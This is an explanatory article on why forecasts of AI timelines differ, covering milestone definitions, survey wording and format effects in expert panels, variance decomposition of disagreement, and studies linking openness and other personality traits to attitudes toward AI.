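# Why forecasters disagree about AI timelines: psychological and epistemic factors

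## What is being forecast, and how far apart are the forecasts?

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect. A government or laboratory that expects very powerful AI in three years will plan differently from one that expects it in thirty. Forecasts differ widely. In November 2026, one group of forecasters thought that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027. Earlier that year, a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at non-physical work, assuming such AI arrives this century. Both groups follow the field closely and can read much the same public evidence.

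### The milestones

Most timelines concern one of a few milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, although definitions vary considerably. OpenAI describes it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, which must be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than the best humans at nearly everything.

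Even after settling on a type of AI, a forecaster has to decide which event counts as its arrival. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several candidates in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including the development of a system with particular abilities, its first large impact on the physical world, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart, so two people who agree entirely about the technology may give different dates because one is forecasting a system in a laboratory and the other a changed economy.

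### How to read a timeline

A single year doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is about when a milestone will be reached. The most common summary of a forecast is the median, the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having been reached. The lower and upper quartiles are the years by which that chance is 25% and 75%. Half of the probability lies between the quartiles, so a wide gap between them means the forecaster is very uncertain.

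The median is often later than the mode, the single most likely year. Suppose someone gives a 15% chance to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 6% to 2031, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. AI timelines tend to have this lopsided shape because the milestone cannot arrive before today and could take a century. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, and seven months later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

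Some distributions have a hump at the near end followed by a long tail. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that many people expect AGI either before 2030 or much later, because companies probably cannot keep increasing the computing power behind AI at the present rate after 2030. Someone with this view might report a median in the late 2030s and still think AGI is unlikely to arrive in those years.

When a survey gives a median and quartiles for "the median expert", the quartiles usually describe how unsure a typical respondent is. They do not mean that a quarter of respondents chose a date before the lower quartile, and they do not include the disagreement between respondents.

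### The people who make the forecasts

Comparisons of timelines usually involve five groups. AI researchers know the technology, but few have training in forecasting. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, in surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The term refers to machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Economists know how earlier technologies spread and how much they raised output. Superforecasters are generalists with a top accuracy record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Company leaders can see systems that the public cannot, but they have a commercial interest in what people expect of AI. Members of the public provide a point of comparison for the other groups.

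The most systematic comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute asks the panel new questions every month, and the survey is due to run for three years. At the launch, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to represent the US population.

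The questions range from benchmark scores and electricity use to jobs, drug discovery and robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which dealt with catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI releases. Panelists give probabilities or quantities and explain them, and the institute can later check many of the answers against events. It can also repeat a question to see whether the same people have changed their minds.

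*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts in LEAP's early waves to uncertainty within each person's own forecast, and the other half to disagreement between people. Much of the spread would therefore remain even if every expert held the same view, because that view would itself be very uncertain. The experts still disagree widely. When asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from AI-discovered drugs, the top quartile of experts gave 50% and the bottom quartile 10%.

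Profession explains very little of this disagreement, which also exists within each profession. The institute compared the expert groups in pairs on every question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists and industry staff on this panel gave broadly similar forecasts, despite economists' reputation for scepticism about AI and industry staff's reputation for optimism.

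### What the panel forecast in spring 2026

Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026 and asked directly about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post instead requires it to outperform "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

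Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%. On that assumption, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

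The often-repeated "median of 2050" applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that is easy to overlook. An 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, multiplied by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 suggests that the typical expert thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by around 2057, some years after the quoted median. These figures are approximate because they combine group medians.

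In Wave 8, panelists also made forecasts about something much nearer and easier to measure, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, times human experts on software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a set level. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that the model succeeds four times in five on tasks that take an expert three hours. Panelists forecast when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours, and what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The table gives these forecasts and the panel's views on AI's wider impact.

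| Wave 8 question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median forecast of the longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Mean expected impact level in 2040, as of summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Mean expected impact level in 2040, as of spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
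| Share expecting a positive overall effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The record horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress that the panel had expected to take until December happened within three weeks.

The impact levels come from the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at Level 8, the technology of a century, and agriculture is at Level 9, the technology of a millennium. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans. In spring 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at Level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of being at Level 9 and an 11%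 chance of being at Level 10. The superforecasters' figures were almost the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

This was the first question LEAP had repeated, and expectations had risen in the nine months since the first wave. Among experts who answered both times, the share whose most likely level was "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters moved further, with their most common choice rising from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". But individual forecasts moved in both directions. 15% of participants raised theirs by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

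The experts' forecasts of AI's impact are hard to reconcile with their forecasts of AGI. They gave a combined 35% chance to levels 9 and 10, which roughly correspond to transformative AI, by 2040, but their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. One figure is an average and the other derives from medians, which may account for part of the difference. Some experts may also expect AI to transform society before it can beat strong professionals in every desk occupation. Either way, a forecast of when AGI will arrive under LEAP's definition is not a forecast of when AI will have large effects.

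Superforecasters, who are commonly assumed to be more cautious than experts, gave slightly earlier dates than experts for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon. The order was the opposite in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while domain experts gave 9%. Only five domain experts answered that question, and it differs from LEAP's, so the comparison is loose. The new gap on AGI is also only three years, while the experts' own quartiles are 26 years apart.

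### Company leaders and individual authors

The heads of AI companies give much earlier dates than the panel. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. His forecast had been five to ten years in August 2025 and three to five by June 2026, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The forecast window has moved from 2030–2035 to roughly 2028–2029. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, which is a reason not to dismiss their forecasts as salesmanship.

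Some independent forecasters expect even faster progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates on November 10, 2026, mainly in response to a METR report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

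Others read the same report and changed their forecasts less. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and don't show whether this would quickly lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field. People with long timelines usually doubt that it would, since progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

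Comparing median forecasts can be misleading, as a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo shows. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects full automation around 2040. These are different milestones. When both considered the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They disagree much less than their dates suggest, and neither considers the other's scenario negligible. Erdil traces the remaining disagreement to the question of how far AI can keep improving itself with a fixed stock of computer chips and data.

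LEAP's Wave 8 survey closed six months before the METR report, which explains some of the gap between LEAP's forecasts and those of these authors, but cannot explain most of it. In April 2026, when the survey opened, Hassabis already considered AGI very likely within five years, while the median expert on the panel gave it about a 20% chance by 2039.

The forecasters may also disagree because they are answering different questions, or because they differ in personality and in how readily they imagine a changed world. They may start from different past cases and trends, or take their dates partly from the people around them.

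## Are the forecasters answering the same question?

AI timelines differ partly because forecasters are asked differently worded questions. The best evidence comes from surveys by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project. Her team often gave different versions of a question to random groups of respondents. Random groups are alike on average, so when their answers differ by decades, the wording is the likely cause.

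### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest of these surveys, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research. The survey ran from October 5 to 24, 2023. AI has advanced so much since then that the dates respondents predicted are mainly of historical interest, but the survey's experiments still show how much wording can matter.

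Two of the questions were about when machines will overtake people at everything. One was about high-level machine intelligence, which requires unaided machines to beat human workers at every task. The other was about the full automation of labour, when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents had to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

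The tasks and occupations milestones are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, can do the surgeon's job. Once machines can do every task, full automation of labour should be feasible or very close. But the 1,714 researchers who answered the tasks question gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 who answered the occupations question gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two groups were closer on the date for a 10% chance, which was 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

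The gap also appeared in both earlier rounds of the survey.

| Survey | Year of 50% chance, every task | Year of 50% chance, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Even the direction in which opinion moved depends on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Between 2022 and 2023 both moved earlier, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A shift is meaningful only between answers to the same question, because switching from one milestone to the other would move the date much further than a year of news about AI has moved it.

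Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in how the survey asked the questions. Only people who answered the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Someone who fears a world war or an economic collapse might therefore give a later date for occupations, although the risk would have to be very large to add seven decades. The other difference is that respondents who were asked about occupations first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They had a hard case in mind when they gave a date for full automation, while nobody had asked the other group to think of the hardest task. Another possible cause is that researchers see a job as more than the sum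 of its tasks.

Another part of the survey gives some reason to think that the tasks question is closer to how researchers see progress in their own work. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time to reach human-level performance in the area would be 19 years. The direct answers were 24 years for every task and 93 years for every occupation. The comparison is loose, because human-level performance in one area of AI is a much smaller achievement than human-level performance at everything. It also shows only which date fits better with the respondents' other beliefs, not which date is right.

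The choice of question also determines whether AI researchers look unusual. In 2023 the median on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was 2039, and a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety gave 2043. The researchers' 2047 is close to these dates, but their 2116 makes them look deeply sceptical of their own field. Both figures come from the same survey, so a writer could cite it to show either that experts agree with forecasters or that they don't.

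One response is to treat the two questions as imperfect measurements of the same belief and pool them. Adamczewski (2024) did this in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and obtained a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Answers to the tasks question alone gave a 50% chance by 2047. Pooling avoids an arbitrary choice between the questions but produces a very wide distribution. Part of that width comes from inconsistency between the two sets of answers rather than from respondents' own uncertainty.

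### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varied the format of its timing questions. Half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability of the milestone arriving would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person kept the same format throughout the survey.

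The 2023 respondents' answers depended on the question's format, which should make no difference to someone with a settled view. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance by 2050 should write "50%" when asked about 2050 and "2050" when asked about 50%. But respondents who named years put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, or around 2040, while those who were given fixed years and named probabilities put it 34 years away, or around 2057. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

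The most likely explanation is that many respondents had no settled distribution in mind and worked out an answer when they saw the question. The years in the question may then have suggested what range was reasonable. Part of the difference may also come from the analysis. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right-hand tail, to each person's three answers, and then averaged the curves. If a respondent gives 10% for ten years ahead, 20% for twenty and 40% for fifty, their 50% date lies beyond fifty years and has to be estimated from the fitted curve. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents state that date directly.

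There is no obvious way to tell which format gets closer to what people believe. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) made this point about the 2016 survey, which showed the same contrast. Grace and colleagues combine the two formats in their headline results, so their date of 2047 is a compromise between one group's answer of roughly 2040 and the other's of roughly 2057.

Researchers expected these machines sooner in 2023 than in 2022, and the format effect does not explain that 13-year shift, even though it is larger. The team used both formats in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37.

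A survey on a different subject found a more complicated pattern. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it would perceive and feel things from its own point of view. They also assigned each person to one of the two formats. The table gives the median answers.

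| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The two question formats produced different answers about distant dates. Researchers who gave probabilities put the chance by 2100 at 70%, while researchers who gave years named 2100 as the year by which the chance would reach 90%. The gap was larger among the public, who gave a 60% chance by 2100 in one format and a 90% chance by 2075 in the other. But when the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the medians of those curves, it found no significant difference between formats (p = 0.88).

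Respondents who had to name a year could not answer "never", which probably explains much of the disagreement at the far end. Asked separately, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and the median member of the public gave 25%. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance cannot truthfully name a year by which the probability reaches 90%, because it stays at or below 75%. They have to leave the question blank or answer as if the event were certain to happen eventually. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the fixed-probability answers earlier and less reliable.

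In the same data, the size of the gap between the two groups depends on the summary statistic. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups, but the mean was 2101 among researchers and 2179 among the public. A minority of people gave very distant years, which raised the mean but not the median.

Rewording does not always change the answers. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered four different questions about the probability of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. Wording also explains only part of the spread in timelines, because people who read identical questions still disagree. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to disagreement between people, and the panelists they compared had all answered the same questions.

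### Forecasts of other people's opinions

Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents to guess other people's answers. Both researchers and the public tended to guess earlier dates than the true medians, though each group accurately guessed its own median year in the fixed-probability format. A person's guess about what others forecast can therefore be quite different from their own forecast, and the first report on LEAP confused the two.

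In one of LEAP's early questions, panelists read descriptions of how advanced AI might be by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. A scenario that bundles several claims may come only partly true, but the institute can still count the panel's votes.

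The first version of the report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, so experts appeared to give the slow scenario a 28% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this presentation. It also cited a 2023 existential risk survey by the same institute, in which different wording changed respondents' estimates by a factor of 750,000. The institute then corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on an online forum. The corrected version states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

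A small example shows why an expected share of votes is not a probability. Suppose the panel has 100 members, and consider three forecasters.

- Ana is sure that AI in 2030 will fall well short of the rapid scenario, and equally sure that 23 panelists will vote for it anyway.
- Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will match the scenario so obviously that all 100 vote for it. Otherwise Ben expects no votes for it.
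- Carla thinks there is a 5% chance that the scenario will come true and win all 100 votes. If it does not come true, Carla expects 19 enthusiasts to vote for it regardless. The average is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 19, or about 23 votes.

Ana, Ben and Carla all answer "23%", but Ana gives the rapid scenario a probability of zero, Ben 23% and Carla 5%. Nobody can infer a panelist's probability from the 23% without knowing how that panelist expects the votes to split. The original wording may have made experts look too bullish or too cautious, and the published average isn't enough to tell which.

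The Forecasting Research Institute's later question counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. This threshold makes the answers true probabilities, but the event being forecast is still the panel's verdict. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept that it has arrived should answer 2040. LEAP's dates could therefore be somewhat later than those its members would give for the technology itself. Hassabis's forecasts of AGI include no such delay because they do not depend on a vote.

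### When AI arrives and what it changes

People may also agree about when AI will reach a given level but disagree about what will follow. A low forecast for economic growth can come from someone who expects little progress in AI, or from someone who expects rapid progress with little effect on output. To tell these two views apart, a survey has to include conditional questions about what would happen if AI reached a stated level.

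Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put such questions to academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030. But the median forecast for annual US growth was only 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters.

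The team then asked about a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Experts expected economic growth in that scenario to rise to around 4% a year. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. These changes are large but have historical precedents, so many experts evidently do not think that very capable AI must produce explosive growth.

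Someone's overall growth forecast combines two sets of beliefs. It is the growth they expect in each scenario, multiplied by the probability they give to that scenario and then added up:

expected growth = Σ P(scenario) × expected growth in that scenario

Two people can therefore reach different totals because they disagree about the probabilities, which concern the pace of AI, or about the growth figures, which concern its effects. Karger and colleagues compared these two sources of disagreement using a variance decomposition, which splits the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into parts that add up to the whole.

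A made-up example shows how this kind of decomposition works. Two economists, Dana and Emil, each give a 50% chance to slow progress and a 50% chance to rapid progress. If progress is slow, both expect growth of 2%. If it is rapid, Dana still expects 2% but Emil expects 4%. Their uncertainty about each growth figure has a standard deviation of one percentage point.

1. The first part is each person's own uncertainty within a scenario. A standard deviation of one point gives a variance of 1, and it is the same in every case.
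2. The next part is disagreement between people within a scenario. If progress is slow, they agree and the variance is 0. If it is rapid, their forecasts of 2% and 4% each lie one point from the average of 3%, so the variance is 1. Both scenarios are equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5.
3. The last part is the difference between scenarios. Average expected growth is 2% under slow progress and 3% under rapid progress. Each lies half a point from the overall mean of 2.5%, so the variance is 0.25.

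The total is 1.75, of which about 57% is personal uncertainty, 29% is disagreement about effects and 14% is the difference between scenarios. Dana and Emil disagree only about what rapid AI would do to the economy.

Karger and colleagues similarly found that real experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Arguing about timelines would therefore do little to bring their growth forecasts closer together.

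A small contribution from the difference between scenarios does not show that the experts agree about timelines. In the example, Dana and Emil give the two scenarios identical probabilities, yet the difference between scenarios accounts for 14% of the variance because neither knows which scenario will happen. If Dana instead gave rapid progress a 10% chance and Emil gave it 90%, but both expected 2% growth either way, the difference between scenarios would contribute nothing to the variance, even though they disagreed sharply about the pace of AI. A small contribution may mean only that the scenario barely affects the growth forecast. This is especially likely for near-term forecasts, since AI that arrives in 2029 has little time to change output in 2030.

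The split also depends on everyone reading the scenario the same way. If one economist takes "surpasses people at many tasks" to mean a better office assistant, and another imagines a workforce of robots, their growth forecasts will differ, and the difference will appear in the decomposition as disagreement about effects. Much of it would really be disagreement about how capable the AI is. A more precise description of the scenario could reveal this.

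## Do open-minded and novelty-seeking people expect AI sooner?

Personality may be one reason people who answer the same question at the same time give AI timelines decades apart. People who enjoy strange ideas may find it easier than those who prefer the familiar to believe that machines will soon do everything people can do. Because personality changes slowly, it could also help explain why most forecasts stay the same after weeks of argument.

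### Four traits that are easy to confuse

In everyday use, "open-mindedness" covers at least four traits. Psychologists measure them with separate questionnaires, and a person can score high on one and low on another.

Openness to experience, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, covers curiosity, imagination and a liking for new ideas. The other four traits are conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious and upset). The Big Five Inventory, a common questionnaire, has ten items on openness, such as "curious about many different things", and people rate how far they agree that each describes them on a five-point scale. Some surveys use the much shorter Ten Item Personality Inventory, which has two items for each trait. For openness, people rate how well "open to new experiences, complex" and "conventional, uncreative" describe them, and a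 higher rating on the second lowers their openness score.

Actively open-minded thinking is the habit of seeking evidence against one's own view and revising that view in response. Questionnaires usually measure it by asking people what they consider good thinking. On a typical item, people score higher if they disagree that changing your mind is a sign of weakness.

Need for cognition is the enjoyment of hard thinking. *EA survey personality traits in the EA community* reports answers from the 2018 survey of the effective altruism community, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good. One of the survey's four items on need for cognition was "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me."

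Liking for new technology is the narrowest of the four. The Affinity for Technology Interaction Scale measures it with questions such as whether people enjoy trying out the functions of new technical systems.

A person can easily have one of these traits without the others. Someone who tries to build a perpetual-motion machine may be imaginative and enjoy abstract problems but refuse to listen to objections. A cautious accountant may dislike novelty but still change a forecast as soon as the figures change. Someone who buys every new gadget may expect AI to lead only to better gadgets.

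### The case for openness

In a Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 spent eight weeks trying to understand each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that some early reviewers suspected that the concerned group was higher in openness than the sceptics. The project team noticed signs that the sceptics were more conscientious. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and communicated more by email. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. These are impressions of behaviour, and the report gives no personality scores for either group.

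The hypothesis that open-minded and novelty-seeking people expect AI sooner is most persuasive with a mechanism. A stable trait such as open-mindedness could give people a general belief about how often strange things happen, and they would rely on that belief when they had little other evidence. The trait would therefore affect distant forecasts much more than near ones.

Suppose Fay believes that half of all startling predictions come true, and Gus believes that a tenth do. Each gives this belief the same weight as ten past cases. They both forecast a startling event for next year, and they know of 90 comparable cases, in 27 of which the event happened. Fay adds 5 imagined successes to the 27 and divides by 100, which gives 32%. Gus adds 1 and gets 28%. For an event at the end of the century with no comparable cases, they have only their starting beliefs, so Fay answers 50% and Gus 10%.

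Similarly, in the project, the groups' expectations for the years up to 2030 explained little of their disagreement about 2100, and eight weeks of discussion hardly narrowed it. If a personality trait had set their starting beliefs, argument would be unlikely to change them.

Neuroticism could also affect forecasts, because anxious people may start out believing that the world is dangerous. That belief would raise their forecasts of catastrophe but would not obviously make them expect powerful AI sooner. Openness could do both, because very capable machines and the end of humanity are both strange prospects, which open-minded people may find easier to believe.

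### Other explanations for the same pattern

The example of Fay and Gus doesn't depend on where their starting beliefs come from. They could have identical personalities but start from different beliefs because Fay studied the history of technology, while Gus spent years forecasting elections and border disputes, where startling outcomes are rare.

The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. This might reflect openness or need for cognition, but a commenter on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues suggested another reason. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe can point out that nothing like it has ever happened, while people who expect a break with the past have to explain how it would come about, which takes several steps whatever their temperament. Another commenter noted that the groups differ in general only if the concerned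 group also reasons this way about other subjects.

The signs of conscientiousness have a similar problem. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, who may have put in long hours and answered on time out of habit from forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were all domain experts, some of whom may have had less time.

Many of the concerned participants came to the project through the effective altruism community, so that community's personality scores are somewhat relevant. Around 1,500 people answered the Big Five items in the 2018 survey, and their average for openness was 5.48 out of 7, the highest of the five traits. But averages for different traits are not comparable, so it is more useful to compare respondents with other people of the same age and gender. In that comparison, *EA survey personality traits in the EA community* reports higher conscientiousness among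 younger men and older women, and lower neuroticism among men, but does not list openness among the differences.

Both reported differences go against the theory that sceptics are more conscientious and worried people are more neurotic. This is weak evidence, because many people in the community do not work on AI, and the relevant comparison is with superforecasters rather than the general population. But even within the community, personality was only weakly associated with which causes people thought most important.

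A further difficulty is that the two groups in the project disagreed mainly about risk. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining what happens in the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If openness separates these groups, it seems to have less to do with whether they expect very capable AI this century than with how much they expect such AI to change.

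Stable traits also cannot explain why forecasts change. Superforecasters were more sceptical about AGI than domain experts in 2022 but gave slightly earlier dates than experts in 2026. Even allowing for the different questions and participants, a change in the two groups' personalities over those four years is an unlikely explanation. Personality could at most explain why one person's forecast stays earlier than another's while both respond to the same news.

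### Openness and attitudes to AI

Psychologists have studied how personality relates to attitudes toward AI much more than how it relates to timelines. They usually measure the link with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other.

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, predicted that open people would be more positive about AI because it promises new possibilities. They tested this on 298 US adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who completed the Big Five Inventory and a twelve-item questionnaire on their thoughts, feelings and intentions regarding AI. Openness had a correlation of 0.14 with a favourable attitude, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in attitudes.

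When the team controlled for age, gender and the other traits, the link with openness fell just short of statistical significance (β = 0.11, p = 0.065). Here β is the change in attitude, in standard deviations, that goes with an increase of one standard deviation in the trait. The result did not support the hypothesis, although Stein and colleagues thought the hypothesis deserved more study before being rejected entirely. Agreeableness predicted attitude much better (β = 0.27), as did a tendency to believe in conspiracies, which went with a more negative attitude (β = −0.22). All eleven predictors together explained only 14% of the variation in attitude.

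Studies in other countries have produced quite different figures. Qi, Zeng and colleagues surveyed 253 students in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu between July and October 2025 (*The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, 2026). Talik analysed answers collected from 922 Polish adults in December 2023 (*The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, 2026). *GAAIS-J* reports results from a Japanese version of a widely used attitude questionnaire, applied to generative AI.

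| Study | Sample | Correlation of openness with a favourable attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Talik | Polish adults | 0.06 |
| Stein and colleagues | US online workers | 0.14 |
| *GAAIS-J* | Japanese respondents | 0.30 |
| Qi and colleagues | Chinese medical students | 0.37 |

The Polish figure is too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the reason could be that Talik used the Ten Item Personality Inventory, and two items give only a rough measure of openness. Rough measurement weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

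observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the Polish version of the inventory ranges from 0.45 to 0.83, depending on the trait, and that of Talik's attitude scale was 0.93. Even if the reliability for openness were only 0.45, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.09. The short questionnaire therefore does not explain the gap between the Polish and Chinese results. Culture might help explain it, and so might the Chinese sample, which consisted entirely of medical students who volunteered for the survey.

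Qi and colleagues used a questionnaire that scores positive and negative attitudes to AI separately. They reverse-coded the negative items, so a higher negative score means more tolerance of AI's shortcomings. Openness had a correlation of 0.25 with this score, and the more open students were more favourable to AI on both scores. The Japanese data show the same tendency. The negative items were not reversed in that study, and openness had a correlation of −0.19 with negative attitudes.

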